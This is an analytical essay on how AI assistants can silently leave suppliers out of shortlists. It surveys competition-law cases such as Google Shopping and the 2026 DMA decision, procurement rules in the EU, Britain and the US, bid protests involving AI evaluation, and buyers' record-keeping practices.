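Around 1980, many US travel agents booked flights through computer systems owned by airlines, chiefly American's Sabre and United's Apollo. The owners listed their own flights ahead of rivals', even when the rivals' flights were better. Agents booked most flights from the first screen, so a flight on a later screen lost sales however good it was. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that preferential display was the competitive reason for creating Sabre.

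The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, banned the practice in 1984 under its power to stop unfair methods of competition. Owners of reservation systems could no longer use an airline's identity to rank flights in the main display. They also had to apply the same criteria to every airline and disclose them on request. A federal appeals court upheld the rules in 1985. The Department of Transportation let the rules lapse in 2004. By then, the US airlines had given up control of the systems and many travellers booked online.

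These rules suited systems that sorted flights by a written formula, because an inspector could check whether the airline's name was one of the inputs. A language model processes suppliers' names along with the rest of its input, and nobody sets how much weight they get. To enforce a similar ban on an assistant, an inspector would have to swap or hide the names and see whether the answers change.

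Smaller airlines also sued under US monopoly law and lost. In *Alaska Airlines v. United Airlines* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that control of a reservation system didn't give American or United the power to eliminate competition in air travel. It also ruled that using power in one market to gain an advantage in another was illegal only if it threatened to create a monopoly in the second market.

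### Google Shopping

EU law has been more receptive to such claims. Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty forbids firms with a dominant position, meaning substantial market power, from abusing it. On 27 June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion under this article for two practices. Google displayed its own price-comparison service in a box with pictures at or near the top of its search results. It also used algorithms that pushed rival comparison sites down the results but exempted its own service. On average, even the best-placed rival appeared only on the fourth page.

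The Commission analysed results from about 1.7 billion searches to prove the effect. The first page received roughly 95% of all clicks, and moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half. The Commission then matched the demotions to falls in traffic and found that certain rivals had suddenly lost 80% or more of their visits from Google in Britain, Germany and France.

Google argued that the Commission should have applied the strict test for refusal to supply, which requires proof that competitors can't do without what the dominant firm withholds. The EU courts disagreed because Google did let rivals into the search results, but on worse terms than its own service. The General Court upheld most of the decision in 2021 but annulled the finding that Google had also harmed competition in general search. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal on 10 September 2024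 (case C-48/22 P), leaving the fine in place.

A supplier would find this proof hard to reproduce for an assistant. Google's rivals could look up their positions in the search results and compare them with their traffic before and after each change. A supplier left out of an assistant's answer has no position to look up, so it would have to ask questions repeatedly to estimate how often the assistant names it. Comparing that rate with traffic would also be hard, because earlier evidence suggests that most visits prompted by an assistant carry no sign that they came from one.

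### Amazon, Naver and Coupang

Amazon's "Buy Box" is closer to an assistant's short list. When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon puts one offer in the box with the purchase buttons, and most sales go through it. The Commission's preliminary view was that Amazon's selection rules favoured its own retail business and sellers that used its delivery service. On 20 December 2022, the Commission made Amazon's commitments binding and closed the case without finding an infringement.

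Amazon promised to treat all sellers equally when choosing the featured offer, and to display a second offer if it differs enough from the first in price or delivery. The first promise lasts five years and the second lasts seven. A rule requiring a second offer could be a model for assistants, because it shows buyers a competing option without anyone having to prove that the first choice was wrong.

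The Korea Fair Trade Commission has penalised two online platforms for manipulating product rankings. One was Naver, the country's leading search portal, which it fined about 26.7 billion won in 2020. It found that Naver had changed its shopping search several times, lowering the scores of products on rival marketplaces and guaranteeing products on its own marketplace a share of the results. The commission relied on the algorithm changes and a sharp rise in the visibility of products from Naver's marketplace as proof. It treated the conduct as both abuse of dominance and deception of customers. The Seoul High Court upheld the fine in 2022, and Naver appealed to the Supreme Court.

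In 2024 the same authority fined the online retailer Coupang about 163 billion won for placing its own goods at the top of search results and having employees review its own-brand products. The case rested only on a claim that Coupang deceived customers, so the authority didn't have to prove that Coupang was dominant. Coupang also challenged the decision in court, so the latest rulings are worth checking before relying on either case.

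### Claims that failed

The British map site Streetmap lost a case whose facts superficially resembled those of Google Shopping. In 2007 Google began showing a clickable map from Google Maps at the top of results for searches about places. Streetmap lost visitors and sued. In *Streetmap v. Google* (2016), the High Court in London assumed for the sake of argument that Google was dominant, but ruled that the new map was not reasonably likely to have an appreciable effect on competition in online maps. It found that the map had not in itself taken an appreciable amount of business from Streetmap.

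The judge added that the map was objectively justified in any case, because it improved the search results and Streetmap's proposed alternatives weren't practical. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal. Unlike the Commission in Google Shopping, Streetmap couldn't connect its losses to the display. A machine shop whose customers leave after adopting an assistant would face the same difficulty, because they might have left for a better or cheaper shop.

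The US Federal Trade Commission closed an investigation into Google's search results in 2013. It concluded that Google had changed its results mainly to improve them and that any harm to competitors was incidental. The provider of an AI assistant that names only four shops could make much the same argument.

### What rivals have recovered

A Commission decision makes it easier to claim damages, because national courts can't contradict its finding that the firm broke the law. The claimant still has to prove its own loss. In November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay the German price-comparison site Idealo about €465 million, including interest, for the conduct in the Google Shopping case. Idealo had asked for at least €3.3 billion. Google said it would appeal.

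Another comparison service has since won in Sweden. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* mentions a Stockholm judgment in favour of Klarna and puts Google's loss at £950 million. More claims are likely. Euronews' *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (2026), published five days after the Commission fined Google again in July 2026, reports in its headline that other companies were preparing to sue.

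These claimants were established businesses with years of traffic data. A shop that has never appeared in an assistant's answers has no earlier period to compare with, so it would have to estimate its loss from similar shops that do appear.

### The 2026 decision on Google Search

The July fine came under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that sets fixed obligations for the largest platforms. The Commission designates a firm as a "gatekeeper" for particular services, such as a search engine or a marketplace. Under Article 6(5), a gatekeeper may not treat its own products and services better than similar third-party ones "in ranking and related indexing and crawling". It must also apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking.

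The mention of indexing and crawling matters for assistants because much silent exclusion happens before anything is ranked. The law's definition of ranking also covers cases in which the user sees only one result.

On 23 July 2026 the European Commission found that Google Search had breached Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act since 7 March 2024, the day the obligation began to apply to Google. The decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), covers Google's services for shopping, flights, trains, lodging, local places, translation, sports results and games. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), €460 million was for the search case and €430 million was for restrictions on app developers.

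PPC Land explains that the Commission asked whether Google offers a service that is distinct from its search engine but appears in or beside the search results, whether third parties offer similar services that also appear there, and whether Google treats its own service more favourably.

A group of results counts as a distinct service if users can do more with it than search the web, such as filter and compare offers before buying. It can also count if Google assembles it from a pre-selected pool of sources instead of searching websites in general. Google argued that a third party's service is similar only if users see it as an alternative. The Commission rejected this and compared what the services do, which avoided the usual dispute over how to define the market.

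To judge whether Google favoured its own services, the Commission looked at prominence in a broad sense, including how often a service appears, how much information it shows, whether it has pictures, and what users can do with it. Treatment is unequal if third parties must, without justification, become Google's business partners to get equal prominence. Google can comply by giving similar services the same prominence as its own or by removing the special prominence of its own services.

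The Commission didn't have to show that anyone had lost traffic or sales. When Google complained that there was no evidence of harm, the Commission answered that its assessment under the DMA doesn't depend on effects. This removes the need to prove effects, which is where Streetmap's case failed.

The fine was about 0.13% of the annual worldwide turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Commission figures reported by PPC Land. The law allowed up to 10%. The Commission took into account that this was one of its first decisions under the DMA. Google had 60 days to comply, and PPC Land's *Google weighs appeal says 890 million euro EU fine kills search* (2026) gives the deadline as 21 September. Google has proposed and tested new displays, which the Commission called substantial progress.

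No appeal against the search fine seems to have been reported. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) covers an appeal against a separate order to share search data.

### What a claimant has to prove

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), adopted on 3 September, set out its current view of Article 102. They don't bind courts, but they show what the Commission looks for. No general rule prohibits a firm, even a dominant one, from favouring its own products. This practice, called self-preferencing, is an abuse only if it departs from "competition on the merits" (roughly, competing by offering something better) and is capable of excluding competitors.

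The guidelines list three further factors that may be relevant. The first is whether the platform is an important source of business that competitors can't effectively replace. The second is whether the difference in treatment is unjustified, for instance because it goes against the platform's own business rationale or because users expect neutrality. The third is whether the treatment is likely to sway users regardless of the product's quality. The Commission doesn't require proof that the firm also demoted its rivals, so promoting its own product can be enough.

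If the conduct distorts competition, the firm can still defend it as objectively necessary or as producing benefits that outweigh the harm. The firm must prove this, and vague claims or appeals to its own commercial interests are not enough. A provider that keeps no record of why its assistant selects some suppliers could find such a defence difficult to prove.

The table compares the two EU routes with what a supplier missing from a public assistant is likely to have.

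| Element | Abuse of dominance (Article 102) | DMA, Article 6(5) | The missing supplier's position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | Dominance in a defined market | Designation of the service by the Commission | Hard to show for a new kind of service |
| Different treatment | Unjustified favouring of the firm's own product | More favourable ranking of the firm's own service than of similar ones | A low surface rate, often with no favoured product to compare with |
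| Effect | Capable of excluding competitors | No proof needed | Lost enquiries that the supplier can't see |
| Justification | The firm must prove necessity or benefits | Only narrow exemptions, such as public health or security | The provider can point to the value of a short list |

Some lawyers and economists doubt that the guidelines make outcomes much easier to predict. Abbott (2026), in *Competing Too Well*, welcomes a single framework but objects that it gives the Commission wide discretion to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful. The Commission did soften its use of presumptions. According to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026), the 2024 draft would have presumed harmful effects for five kinds of conduct, including predatory pricing and exclusivity rebates. Self-preferencing wasn't one of them, so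 it would have required proof of likely effects even under the draft.

### When no product is favoured and nobody intended it

The fifth shop's claim against the pump manufacturer would fail at the start because the manufacturer is one buyer among many, and competition law generally lets a private firm without market power buy from whomever it likes. A claim against the provider of a widely used assistant is more plausible but also fits the tests badly.

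Lack of intent is the smaller problem, because abuse of dominance is an objective concept in EU law and a firm can commit it without meaning to exclude anyone. Under the DMA, a firm can breach the rules without intention or negligence, though these matter for the fine. In the Google case, the Commission reasoned that Google could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules. It would be harder to say this of a provider whose embedding model ranks long brochures too low if the provider has never tested for the problem.

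The lack of a favoured product matters more, because without one the claimant can't argue that the provider used its power in one market to win business in another. The provider has no connection to the four listed shops and gains nothing from the fifth shop's absence. The three questions from the Google Search decision also can't be answered if the provider offers nothing similar to what the supplier sells.

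Article 102 also covers discrimination between a dominant firm's trading partners, even when the firm competes with neither of them. In *MEO* (2018), a Portuguese television company complained that a collecting society for performers charged it more than a rival. The Court of Justice held that the difference in treatment must be capable of distorting competition between the customers, which a disadvantage to one of them doesn't establish by itself, and that a court must consider all the circumstances. The Court also noted that a dominant firm that doesn't compete with its customers usually has no interest in driving one of them out of the market.

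A machine shop would struggle to meet this test. It has no contract with the provider, so it may not count as a trading partner. Missing one set of enquiries is also unlikely to distort competition among hundreds of machine shops, even if it badly hurts this one.

A refusal-to-supply claim is no easier to prove. The shop would have to show that it can't do business without the assistant, but most of its customers probably still find it in other ways.

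The second sentence of Article 6(5) may offer more, because its duty to rank on fair and non-discriminatory conditions could apply between two third parties. Whether that duty reaches beyond comparisons with the gatekeeper's own services is open to dispute. Article 6(12) of the DMA also requires fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory general conditions of access to designated search engines. This rule would fit a condition that shuts out a whole class of businesses better than it would fit one shop's missing record.

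### Whether the rules reach AI assistants

At the end of 2025 the Commission supervised 23 designated services run by seven gatekeepers. None of these services was an AI assistant, and no assistant seems to have been designated since. The DMA can cover "virtual assistants", which it defines to include software that answers written questions and gives access to other services. That could describe an assistant with shopping functions, but the Commission would have to designate it before the DMA's obligations applied.

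The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre generally wary of new platform rules, notes that AI features built into a service designated under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) are subject to that service's obligations. Amazon's marketplace is designated, so this reasoning would cover the shopping assistant inside it. The same assistant, offered by a new company as a separate app, could fall outside the DMA however many people used it.

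Google's AI search features are the most likely test. The July decision doesn't cover AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's search results) or AI Mode (Google's conversational search). The Commission says only that Google has made proposals for applying the decision's principles to both, and that talks continue. PPC Land argues that the decision's reasoning would readily apply to them. An AI answer that lets people compare offers from a pool of merchants' product feeds does resemble what the Commission called a distinct service.

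A Frankfurt court was more cautious in 2025, when it dismissed a case brought by a group of doctors over an AI Overview on a surgical procedure. PPC Land reports that the court read "separate product" in Article 6(5) narrowly but acknowledged that it remains unresolved whether such summaries are simply part of a search engine. The court also accepted that Google can be liable for false information in the summaries, which helps a business that an answer describes wrongly more than one it leaves out.

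In Germany, section 19a of the competition act lets the national competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, designate firms of "paramount significance" across markets and then forbid them to favour their own offers in how they present offers. It has designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Because the designation applies to the whole firm rather than one service, it could cover a new assistant from any of the five, but again the main concern is a firm's own offers.

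Britain's approach fits silent exclusion somewhat better. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the authority to impose conduct requirements on the company. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the separate Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the authority proposed a fair-ranking requirement, under which Google would have to show that it ranks businesses fairly and provide an effective way to raise problems. A website owner could use this process without proving that Google had favoured its own service. However, the proposal applies to Google's search results and would not help suppliers that a company's internal assistant leaves out.

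### The French authority's concerns

The French Autorité de la concurrence has gone furthest in considering assistants as gateways to merchants. In its July 2026 opinion, it found no infringement but warned that assistants could discriminate between services or favour the provider's own, and that partnerships or advertising could influence their answers. It also warned that providers could gain more power over which merchants get customers if assistants show few offers per answer and select them by unclear or discriminatory criteria.

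This last concern doesn't depend on the provider selling anything, so it is the closest any of these authorities has come to addressing silent exclusion. But it remains a policy concern, and a merchant can't sue on it.

Both sides could use the opinion's figures. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the worldwide sector in May 2026. But AI agents sent merchants' websites less than 5% of their traffic in France, so it is hard to argue that an assistant is an important source of business that merchants can't replace. The Autorité expects that traffic share could approach 25% by 2030. The browsing studies also found that direct traffic understates the influence of assistants.

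The Autorité made six recommendations:

- Enforce the existing rules fully, and try guidelines and consultation before new legislation, which should preferably come from the EU.
- Watch large technology firms' stakes in rival AI companies, users' freedom to choose a different assistant, and the settings that affect which services an assistant selects, ranks or recommends.
- Protect fair access to the channels through which assistants reach users, including cloud marketplaces for AI models.
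- Help users compare offers, and have public technical experts test AI agents.
- Make it easier for services to work with outside assistants and for users to move their data between assistants.
- Keep the technical standards for shopping by AI agents open and transparent.

The scrutiny of selection settings and the public testing are the most useful of these for a missing supplier. A regulator could use its investigative powers to obtain retrieval logs that no supplier can see, but it would need a list of eligible suppliers to identify who was absent.

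### How a recommendation can harm competition

Economists have tried to state the possible harms without assuming that the platform sells a rival product. Franck and Peitz start from a simple rule in which a platform gives offer $i$ a score for user $u$ and recommends the offer with the highest score:

$$s_{iu} = v_{iu} - \alpha p_i$$

Here $v_{iu}$ is the platform's estimate of the offer's value to the user, $p_i$ is the offer's price, and $\alpha$ is the weight given to price. The platform ranks offers by estimated value minus price when $\alpha = 1$ and ignores price when $\alpha = 0$.

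In the earlier example, the fifth shop charged \$1,050 for a valve body worth \$1,200, and the listed shops charged \$900 for one worth \$1,000. The fifth shop scores higher at $\alpha = 0$ and at $\alpha = 1$, and falls behind only if $\alpha$ is above about 1.33. Franck and Peitz show that $\alpha = 2 - 1/\lambda$ when all sellers have the same costs, where $\lambda$ is the weight the platform gives to buyers' gains and $1 - \lambda$ is the weight it gives to sellers' gains. Under that assumption, $\alpha$ can't exceed 1, so no balance between buyers and sellers would justify ranking the fifth shop lower. A platform's ranking can be poor even if the platform sells no products of its own.

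The paper then separates two kinds of harm. One is foreclosure, where the platform uses recommendations to weaken competition. It may divert customers from suppliers whose competition keeps a favoured offer's price down, or protect its own position by making other routes to customers less viable. An assistant could protect its position this way by dropping shops that offer lower prices on their own websites.

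A platform exploits users or businesses when it uses recommendations to extract more money from them. It might steer buyers towards offers on which it earns a higher commission, or make unpaid recommendations less useful so that suppliers have to buy placement. This gives a provider a motive for silent exclusion even if it sells nothing except access to buyers. Article 102 covers exploitative abuse, but the Commission's new guidelines don't deal with it in detail.

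Neither theory describes a shop that goes missing because of a typing error or a weak embedding. Such a fault can still help the shop's competitors, but the provider has no strategy that an authority could order it to abandon. Franck and Peitz observe in their companion paper that the DMA regulates only certain uses of the power to recommend, not the power itself. They add that this power is hard to police after the event, partly because ranking is a continuous series of design choices rather than a single act of exclusion.

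### An accurate list can still leave buyers worse off

Competition cases tend to treat ranking on merit as the remedy. Guo and colleagues show in a theoretical model that some buyers can be worse off even when an assistant ranks products correctly. In the model, a platform sells a high-quality and a low-quality product, and a medium-quality one is available elsewhere. Without AI, shoppers compare only the platform's two products. The assistant considers all three and shows each shopper the two that suit them best.

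The shoppers in the model give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out. Suppose the best product is worth \$100 to a shopper and costs \$60, while the worst is worth \$40 and costs \$30. Quality differs proportionally more than price, so quality stands out. The shopper buys the best product and gains \$40.

The assistant then adds a product worth \$90 that costs \$51 to the short list, and competition lowers the best product's price to \$58. The best product is still listed first, but the two are now so close in quality that price stands out. If the shopper therefore counts quality at only 65% of its true value, the best product seems to offer a gain of \$7 and the other one \$7.50. The shopper switches to the other product and gains \$39, \$1 less than before, even though the best product has become cheaper.

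Guo and colleagues find that such losses can occur while shoppers as a group gain. In their model, the seller outside the platform also goes from no sales to a profit, so including a missing supplier can help that supplier and most buyers while hurting a few. The model uses no purchase data, and professional buyers who compare written quotes may be less prone to the error. Still, the result means a regulator can't treat an accurate ranking as proof that nobody was harmed, or one buyer's loss as proof of bias.

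### The case for waiting

ICLE argues in its comments to the Autorité's 2026 consultation that existing competition law can deal with exclusion by AI firms. It says authorities have long experience with firms that tie products together or favour their own, and that the basic tests are the same when AI is involved. It adds that new rules could lock in obligations for products that are still changing quickly. ICLE accepts that waiting is also risky, because harmful conduct may become entrenched.

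Its main evidence is that new AI companies keep entering the market and attracting investment. It also argues that an assistant's users gain little when others join, unlike a social network's users. A single company may therefore not come to dominate the market for assistants, as happened in some earlier platform markets.

The Autorité's figure of 84% for three firms weakens this argument but doesn't refute it. Two of the three, OpenAI and Anthropic, are fairly new companies that grew without owning a search engine or a phone system, and many people use more than one assistant. But the Autorité also found that established technology firms have an advantage because they can build assistants into products people already use.

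ICLE has a stronger argument about the DMA's uneven coverage. If two assistants leave out the same supplier, it makes little sense for the supplier's rights to depend on whether one of them is part of a designated search engine. But that is as much a reason to widen the rules as to hold back. ICLE's comments also concern competition between AI firms more than the treatment of the businesses they recommend. More competition among assistants will help the fifth shop only if some of the new assistants can find it, and their shared sources and preferences make that less likely.

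## What a buyer who uses an assistant owes to suppliers

Public bodies have duties even to suppliers they have never heard of, whereas private companies mostly don't. But many of the most detailed public procurement rules protect firms that have already bid, and silent exclusion usually happens before that.

### Where a supplier can drop out of a purchase

| Stage | How an assistant can exclude a supplier | What the supplier can do |
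| --- | --- | --- |
| Market research | The buyer writes the requirements around the firms the assistant names, or concludes that only one firm can do the job | Bid anyway, if the buyer advertises the contract and the requirements don't rule the supplier out |
| Choosing whom to invite | The supplier isn't on the list | Usually nothing, because it doesn't know about the purchase |
| Scoring bids | The assistant misreads a bid or scores it too low | Ask for the reasons and challenge them |
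| Award | The assistant recommends another bidder | Ask for the reasons and challenge them |

An open tender, in which any supplier can answer a public notice, gives the best protection. If a city in Ohio advertises for valve bodies and its assistant names only four shops, a fifth can still bid. But the city's engineer might require a five-axis milling machine because all four named shops have one. The fifth shop, which makes the part equally well on older machines, then couldn't bid, though it could at least see the notice and object.

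Small purchases, invited quotations and private sourcing often have no public notice, so the assistant's list can determine who takes part. Some purchasing software searches only among firms the buyer already knows. Oracle's *Redwood*, a guide to a feature of its purchasing software, describes an AI tool that suggests suppliers from a company's past orders, awards, invitations and bids, by default over the previous 24 months. A supplier with no such history can't appear, however well it fits the buyer's needs. *AI-powered RFx Intelligence for Strategic Supplier Excellence* (2025), a project at MIT, built a chatbot that uses a company's past bid documents to find suppliers. Its five evaluation criteria included truthfulness and relevance, but not whether suitable suppliers were missing.

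### Public buyers in the EU and Britain

In the EU, Directive 2014/24 governs most large public contracts. Article 18 requires public buyers to treat suppliers equally and act transparently. It also forbids them to design a purchase with the intention of unduly favouring or disadvantaging certain suppliers, but a buyer who trusts a faulty assistant has no such intention. Article 42 may be more useful to a supplier the assistant left out, because it forbids specifications that create unjustified obstacles to competition, whatever the buyer intended. The requirement for a five-axis machine could be such an obstacle.

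For contracts above the directive's thresholds, most procedures start with a public notice, and the buyer then chooses among the firms that respond. Under Article 32, a buyer can skip the notice if, for technical reasons, only one supplier can do the work and no reasonable alternative exists. An assistant's naming only one firm doesn't establish that there is no reasonable alternative. Article 84 requires buyers to keep enough documentation to justify their decisions at every stage, for at least three years after the award.

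The directive still applies but may not last much longer. On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a Public Procurement Act that would apply directly in every member state. According to Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act* (2026), companies could bid anywhere in the EU through any connected national platform, which should make it easier for suppliers to find tenders themselves. The number of award procedures would fall from five to three, according to TNW's *EU proposes a single procurement rulebook with a European preference*. The EU institutions aim to finish negotiating by the end of 2027, according to the briefing *Public Procurement Act* (2026).

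Britain's Procurement Act 2023 took effect in February 2025. Section 12 requires public buyers to treat suppliers the same unless a difference between them justifies different treatment, and to consider the barriers that small firms face. Section 16 requires buyers to avoid distorting competition when they consult the market before a tender, but it concerns contact with suppliers and other people, so a search with an assistant may fall outside it. Section 98 requires records that explain "material" decisions, broadly those that the Act requires a buyer to make or publish information about. These clearly include the award, but perhaps not decisions made during early research. For contracts below the Act's thresholds, buyers can often invite selected suppliers without advertising.

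Official British guidance contains little about buyers' own shortlists. *PPN 017* (2025), a government notice on AI in procurement, tells central government bodies to take care that AI is used appropriately, but it deals mainly with buying AI systems and with bidders who use AI to write their tenders. Sanchez-Graells's *Did you use AI to write this tender?* criticised an earlier version for treating different policy issues together. He distinguishes a public buyer's own use of AI to select suppliers or award contracts from the purchase of AI and from bidders' use of it.

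### The rewritten American rules

US federal agencies follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the Trump administration has been rewriting since 2025. According to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), nearly all agencies already use the new text in place of the codified rules. The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, began proposing the new text as permanent rules in June 2026. Wiley reported then that final rules were widely expected to take effect within the year, so suppliers should check which version is in force.

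An agency must do market research before it asks for offers above the "simplified acquisition threshold", which is $350,000 for most purchases. Part 10 of the council's *FAR Overhaul* doesn't prescribe a method, so an agency can use an assistant. The agency must document the results in a way that suits the size and complexity of the purchase, but it doesn't have to record what it asked the assistant or which firms it considered.

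Part 6 of the *FAR Overhaul* makes "full and open competition" the general rule above the threshold. An agency that wants to buy from one supplier because no other can meet its needs must write a justification that describes its market research and lists any firms that wrote to express interest. The agency normally publishes the justification within 14 days after the award, so a supplier that was wrongly ruled out and missed any earlier notice may learn of the mistake only after another firm has the contract.

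The contracting officer can approve this justification alone for contracts worth up to $900,000. The proposed rules would raise that limit to $10 million at the Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard, according to Wiley. A single official who relied on an assistant could then certify that a $10 million contract has only one possible supplier.

Purchases under the simplified procedures are outside Part 6. Under the codified rules for them, contracting officers were not to limit their requests to well-known brands. They were to consider asking at least three sources and, whenever practicable, to ask two they hadn't asked the previous time. Part 13 of the *FAR Overhaul*, which now covers only small purchases of noncommercial products and services, contains none of these instructions. It requires agencies to promote competition "to the maximum extent practicable" and to record the procedures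 they used and the number of quotations received. Small commercial purchases have moved to Part 12, as GovWin IQ's *Navigating the Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* explains.

The instruction to try two new sources would have been a useful check on an assistant that keeps naming the same four shops.

Part 13 also reserves these small purchases for small businesses. An agency can generally open a purchase to larger firms if it doesn't expect competitive offers from at least two small ones. If an assistant overlooks small firms, they could therefore lose the reservation as well as a place on the list.

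### What protests have decided about AI

No reported protest or ruling from 2025 or 2026 seems to concern a supplier that an AI assistant never found. The known disputes about AI come from firms that bid and lost.

The most detailed allegations come from Trax International, which lost an Army contract for support services at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The winner, Southwest Range Services, bid $449.4 million, $29.4 million more than Trax. The Army had marked Trax down for planning to "mirror" the range's organisational structure when it reassigned existing staff. Trax replied that its proposal had mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section.

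Trax first protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal contract awards. In GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026), the Army conceded that it had assigned this weakness by mistake. GAO denied the protest on 14 May, partly because the official who chose the winner hadn't relied on the weakness. None of the grounds that GAO decided concerned AI.

Trax then sued in the Court of Federal Claims in late July. Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026) reports that Trax now blames the mistaken weakness on an AI tool that invented references to its proposal. The company also says the Army's records don't show whether people or software identified the winner's strengths. The Army declined to comment, and no ruling seems to have been reported.

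In an earlier protest, Salient CRGT alleged that a Defense Department agency had used AI instead of human evaluators for a $472 million order. On 5 January 2026 GAO denied the protest and treated the AI allegation as abandoned. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* (2026) suggests that Salient lacked the information to support the allegation. It also quotes a solicitation for another contract under which the data from the AI tool's reports "is not saved", so a losing bidder would have little to examine.

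An agency that keeps poor records can also lose its contract. *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* (Perry, 2026) describes a January ruling in which the Court of Federal Claims blocked an Army order because the Army hadn't explained its evaluation well enough for the court to review it. That case didn't involve AI, but PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* predicts that the first successful protest over AI evaluation will probably succeed because of missing documentation.

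A supplier that never bid is in a weaker position. The closest case seems to be *Hydraulics International v. United States*, about a single-source purchase. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the court sharply criticised the Army's market research, but the protester still lost because it lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case. Pillsbury also reports that in August 2025 GAO dismissed another protest against a single-source order because the company, Economic Systems, had spoken up too late. Suppliers therefore have to watch for public notices themselves.

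According to the National Law Review, losing bidders may get their first hint of AI use from a debriefing, the meeting or letter in which an agency explains its decision. A firm that the agency never invited to bid doesn't get a debriefing.

### What private buyers owe

A private company is usually free to buy from whomever it likes. The main exception is discrimination law. In the US, the federal statute Section 1981 bars race discrimination in making contracts, including those with suppliers. The supplier has to prove intentional discrimination and, since the Supreme Court's *Comcast* decision (2020), that race was a but-for cause of its loss. This is very hard to prove if nobody knows why the assistant left the supplier out. The case would be stronger if the company knew that its assistant marked down firms with owners of one race and kept using it anyway.

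EU law protects some self-employed people in a similar way. In *J.K. v TP* (2023), a Polish broadcaster stopped giving work to a self-employed video editor, allegedly because of his sexual orientation. The Court of Justice held that the freedom to choose a contractor doesn't permit refusing someone on that ground. The ruling concerns people who do the work themselves, so it would probably not help a machine shop with thirty employees.

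Internal purchasing policies bind a company's staff, but an outside supplier generally can't enforce them. An assistant that suggests the same four shops every time can also defeat the purpose of a policy requiring three quotations, even when the company complies with it.

Many companies have also promised customers or investors that they will buy more from small, local or minority-owned suppliers. Audits of public assistants found that small firms appear much less often than large ones, so a company could break such a promise without anyone deciding to. Favoring suppliers by race to correct this is legally risky in the US. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women because it probably violated Section 1981. Reserving a place for small or local firms doesn't raise the same problem.

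Directors also owe the company a duty of care, for the benefit of its owners. Courts rarely second-guess ordinary purchasing decisions, but a board would have more to explain if it knew the assistant kept missing cheaper suppliers and the board did nothing about it. The fifth shop couldn't sue over this, because directors don't owe this duty to suppliers.

### A record for each shortlist

Both kinds of buyer can keep a short record of every shortlist an assistant helps draw up. Suppose the pump manufacturer needs 40 valve bodies, and the fifth shop's database record still gives the wrong state. The manufacturer has a separate list of 200 eligible shops, which it compiled from a certification register and a trade directory.

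| Entry | What the buyer records |
| --- | --- |
| Question asked | The buyer's request for Ohio shops that can make 40 stainless valve bodies, and the search query that the assistant derived from it |
| Eligible set | 200 shops, with the date of the list; 199 of them passed the assistant's location filter |
| Names returned | Shops A, B, C and D, in that order |
| Version | The model, instructions, filters, number of results passed on and date of the search index |
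| Human additions | The fifth shop, after the buyer corrected its state |
| Reason for stopping | Five requests for quotations; company policy requires three, and more would delay the order |

The second line is the useful one, because all 200 shops are in Ohio and should have passed the filter. The buyer looks up the missing shop, finds the typing error and asks the shop for a quotation.

"The assistant gave four names" is a poor reason to stop looking for suppliers, because a software setting determines that number. A deadline or a spending limit is a better reason because someone can check it later.

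Software can fill in most of these entries, but somebody has to compile the list of eligible shops. Two working days at \$60 an hour would cost \$960, or \$40 per purchase for a buyer who makes 24 purchases a year. Ten minutes of the buyer's time adds \$10 to each purchase. A company's lawyers may worry that the record could become evidence against it, but for a public buyer the lack of a record is probably the greater risk.

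### The cheaper rule of adding one outsider

A much simpler rule is to invite one shop from outside the assistant's list to quote on every purchase, as in the earlier test of random invitations. This takes perhaps half an hour of the buyer's time, or \$30. If all shops' quotations are spread evenly between a low price $a$ and a high price $b$, the expected lowest of $n$ quotations is

$$a + \frac{b-a}{n+1}$$

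With prices between \$850 and \$1,000, the expected lowest price is \$880 with four quotations and \$875 with five. The fifth quotation therefore saves about \$5 per part, or \$200 on an order of 40. The saving covers the buyer's time on any order of more than six parts. It would be smaller if the shops outside the list tend to be worse.

The rule does little for any particular shop. If the buyer makes 24 purchases a year and each time invites one shop at random from the 196 that the assistant didn't name, a given shop will wait about eight years on average for an invitation. The buyer also has to draw from the separate list of 200, because the database puts the fifth shop in the wrong state.

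For occasional small orders, the extra quotation and an automatic log of the question, the names and the version are probably enough. A company that buys machined parts every two weeks has good reason to use both the random draw and the record, since together they cost about \$80 per purchase and the record can reveal a specific error that the draw would probably miss for years. In software like Oracle's, which learns from past invitations, inviting a new shop may also lead the tool to suggest it next time.

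## Who answers for an exclusion along the chain of firms

A buyer that records its shortlists will sometimes find a fault it can't repair, because the fault is in another firm's index or model. Up to six parties contribute to a single answer. The party that could fix the fault most cheaply often has no legal duty to do so, and a supplier left out of the answer has few legal claims against any of these parties.

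### What each party can repair

An assistant's provider may be two companies, a model maker that trains the language model and a vendor that builds the assistant around it. A third company may run the search.

| Party | What it controls | What it knows | Its cheapest repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model maker | The model's preferences among the records it reads | How the model behaves in tests | Reduce the preference for familiar names in training |
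| Search or index operator | Which pages the index contains and how the search ranks them | Which sites its crawler failed to read | Crawl the missing sites |
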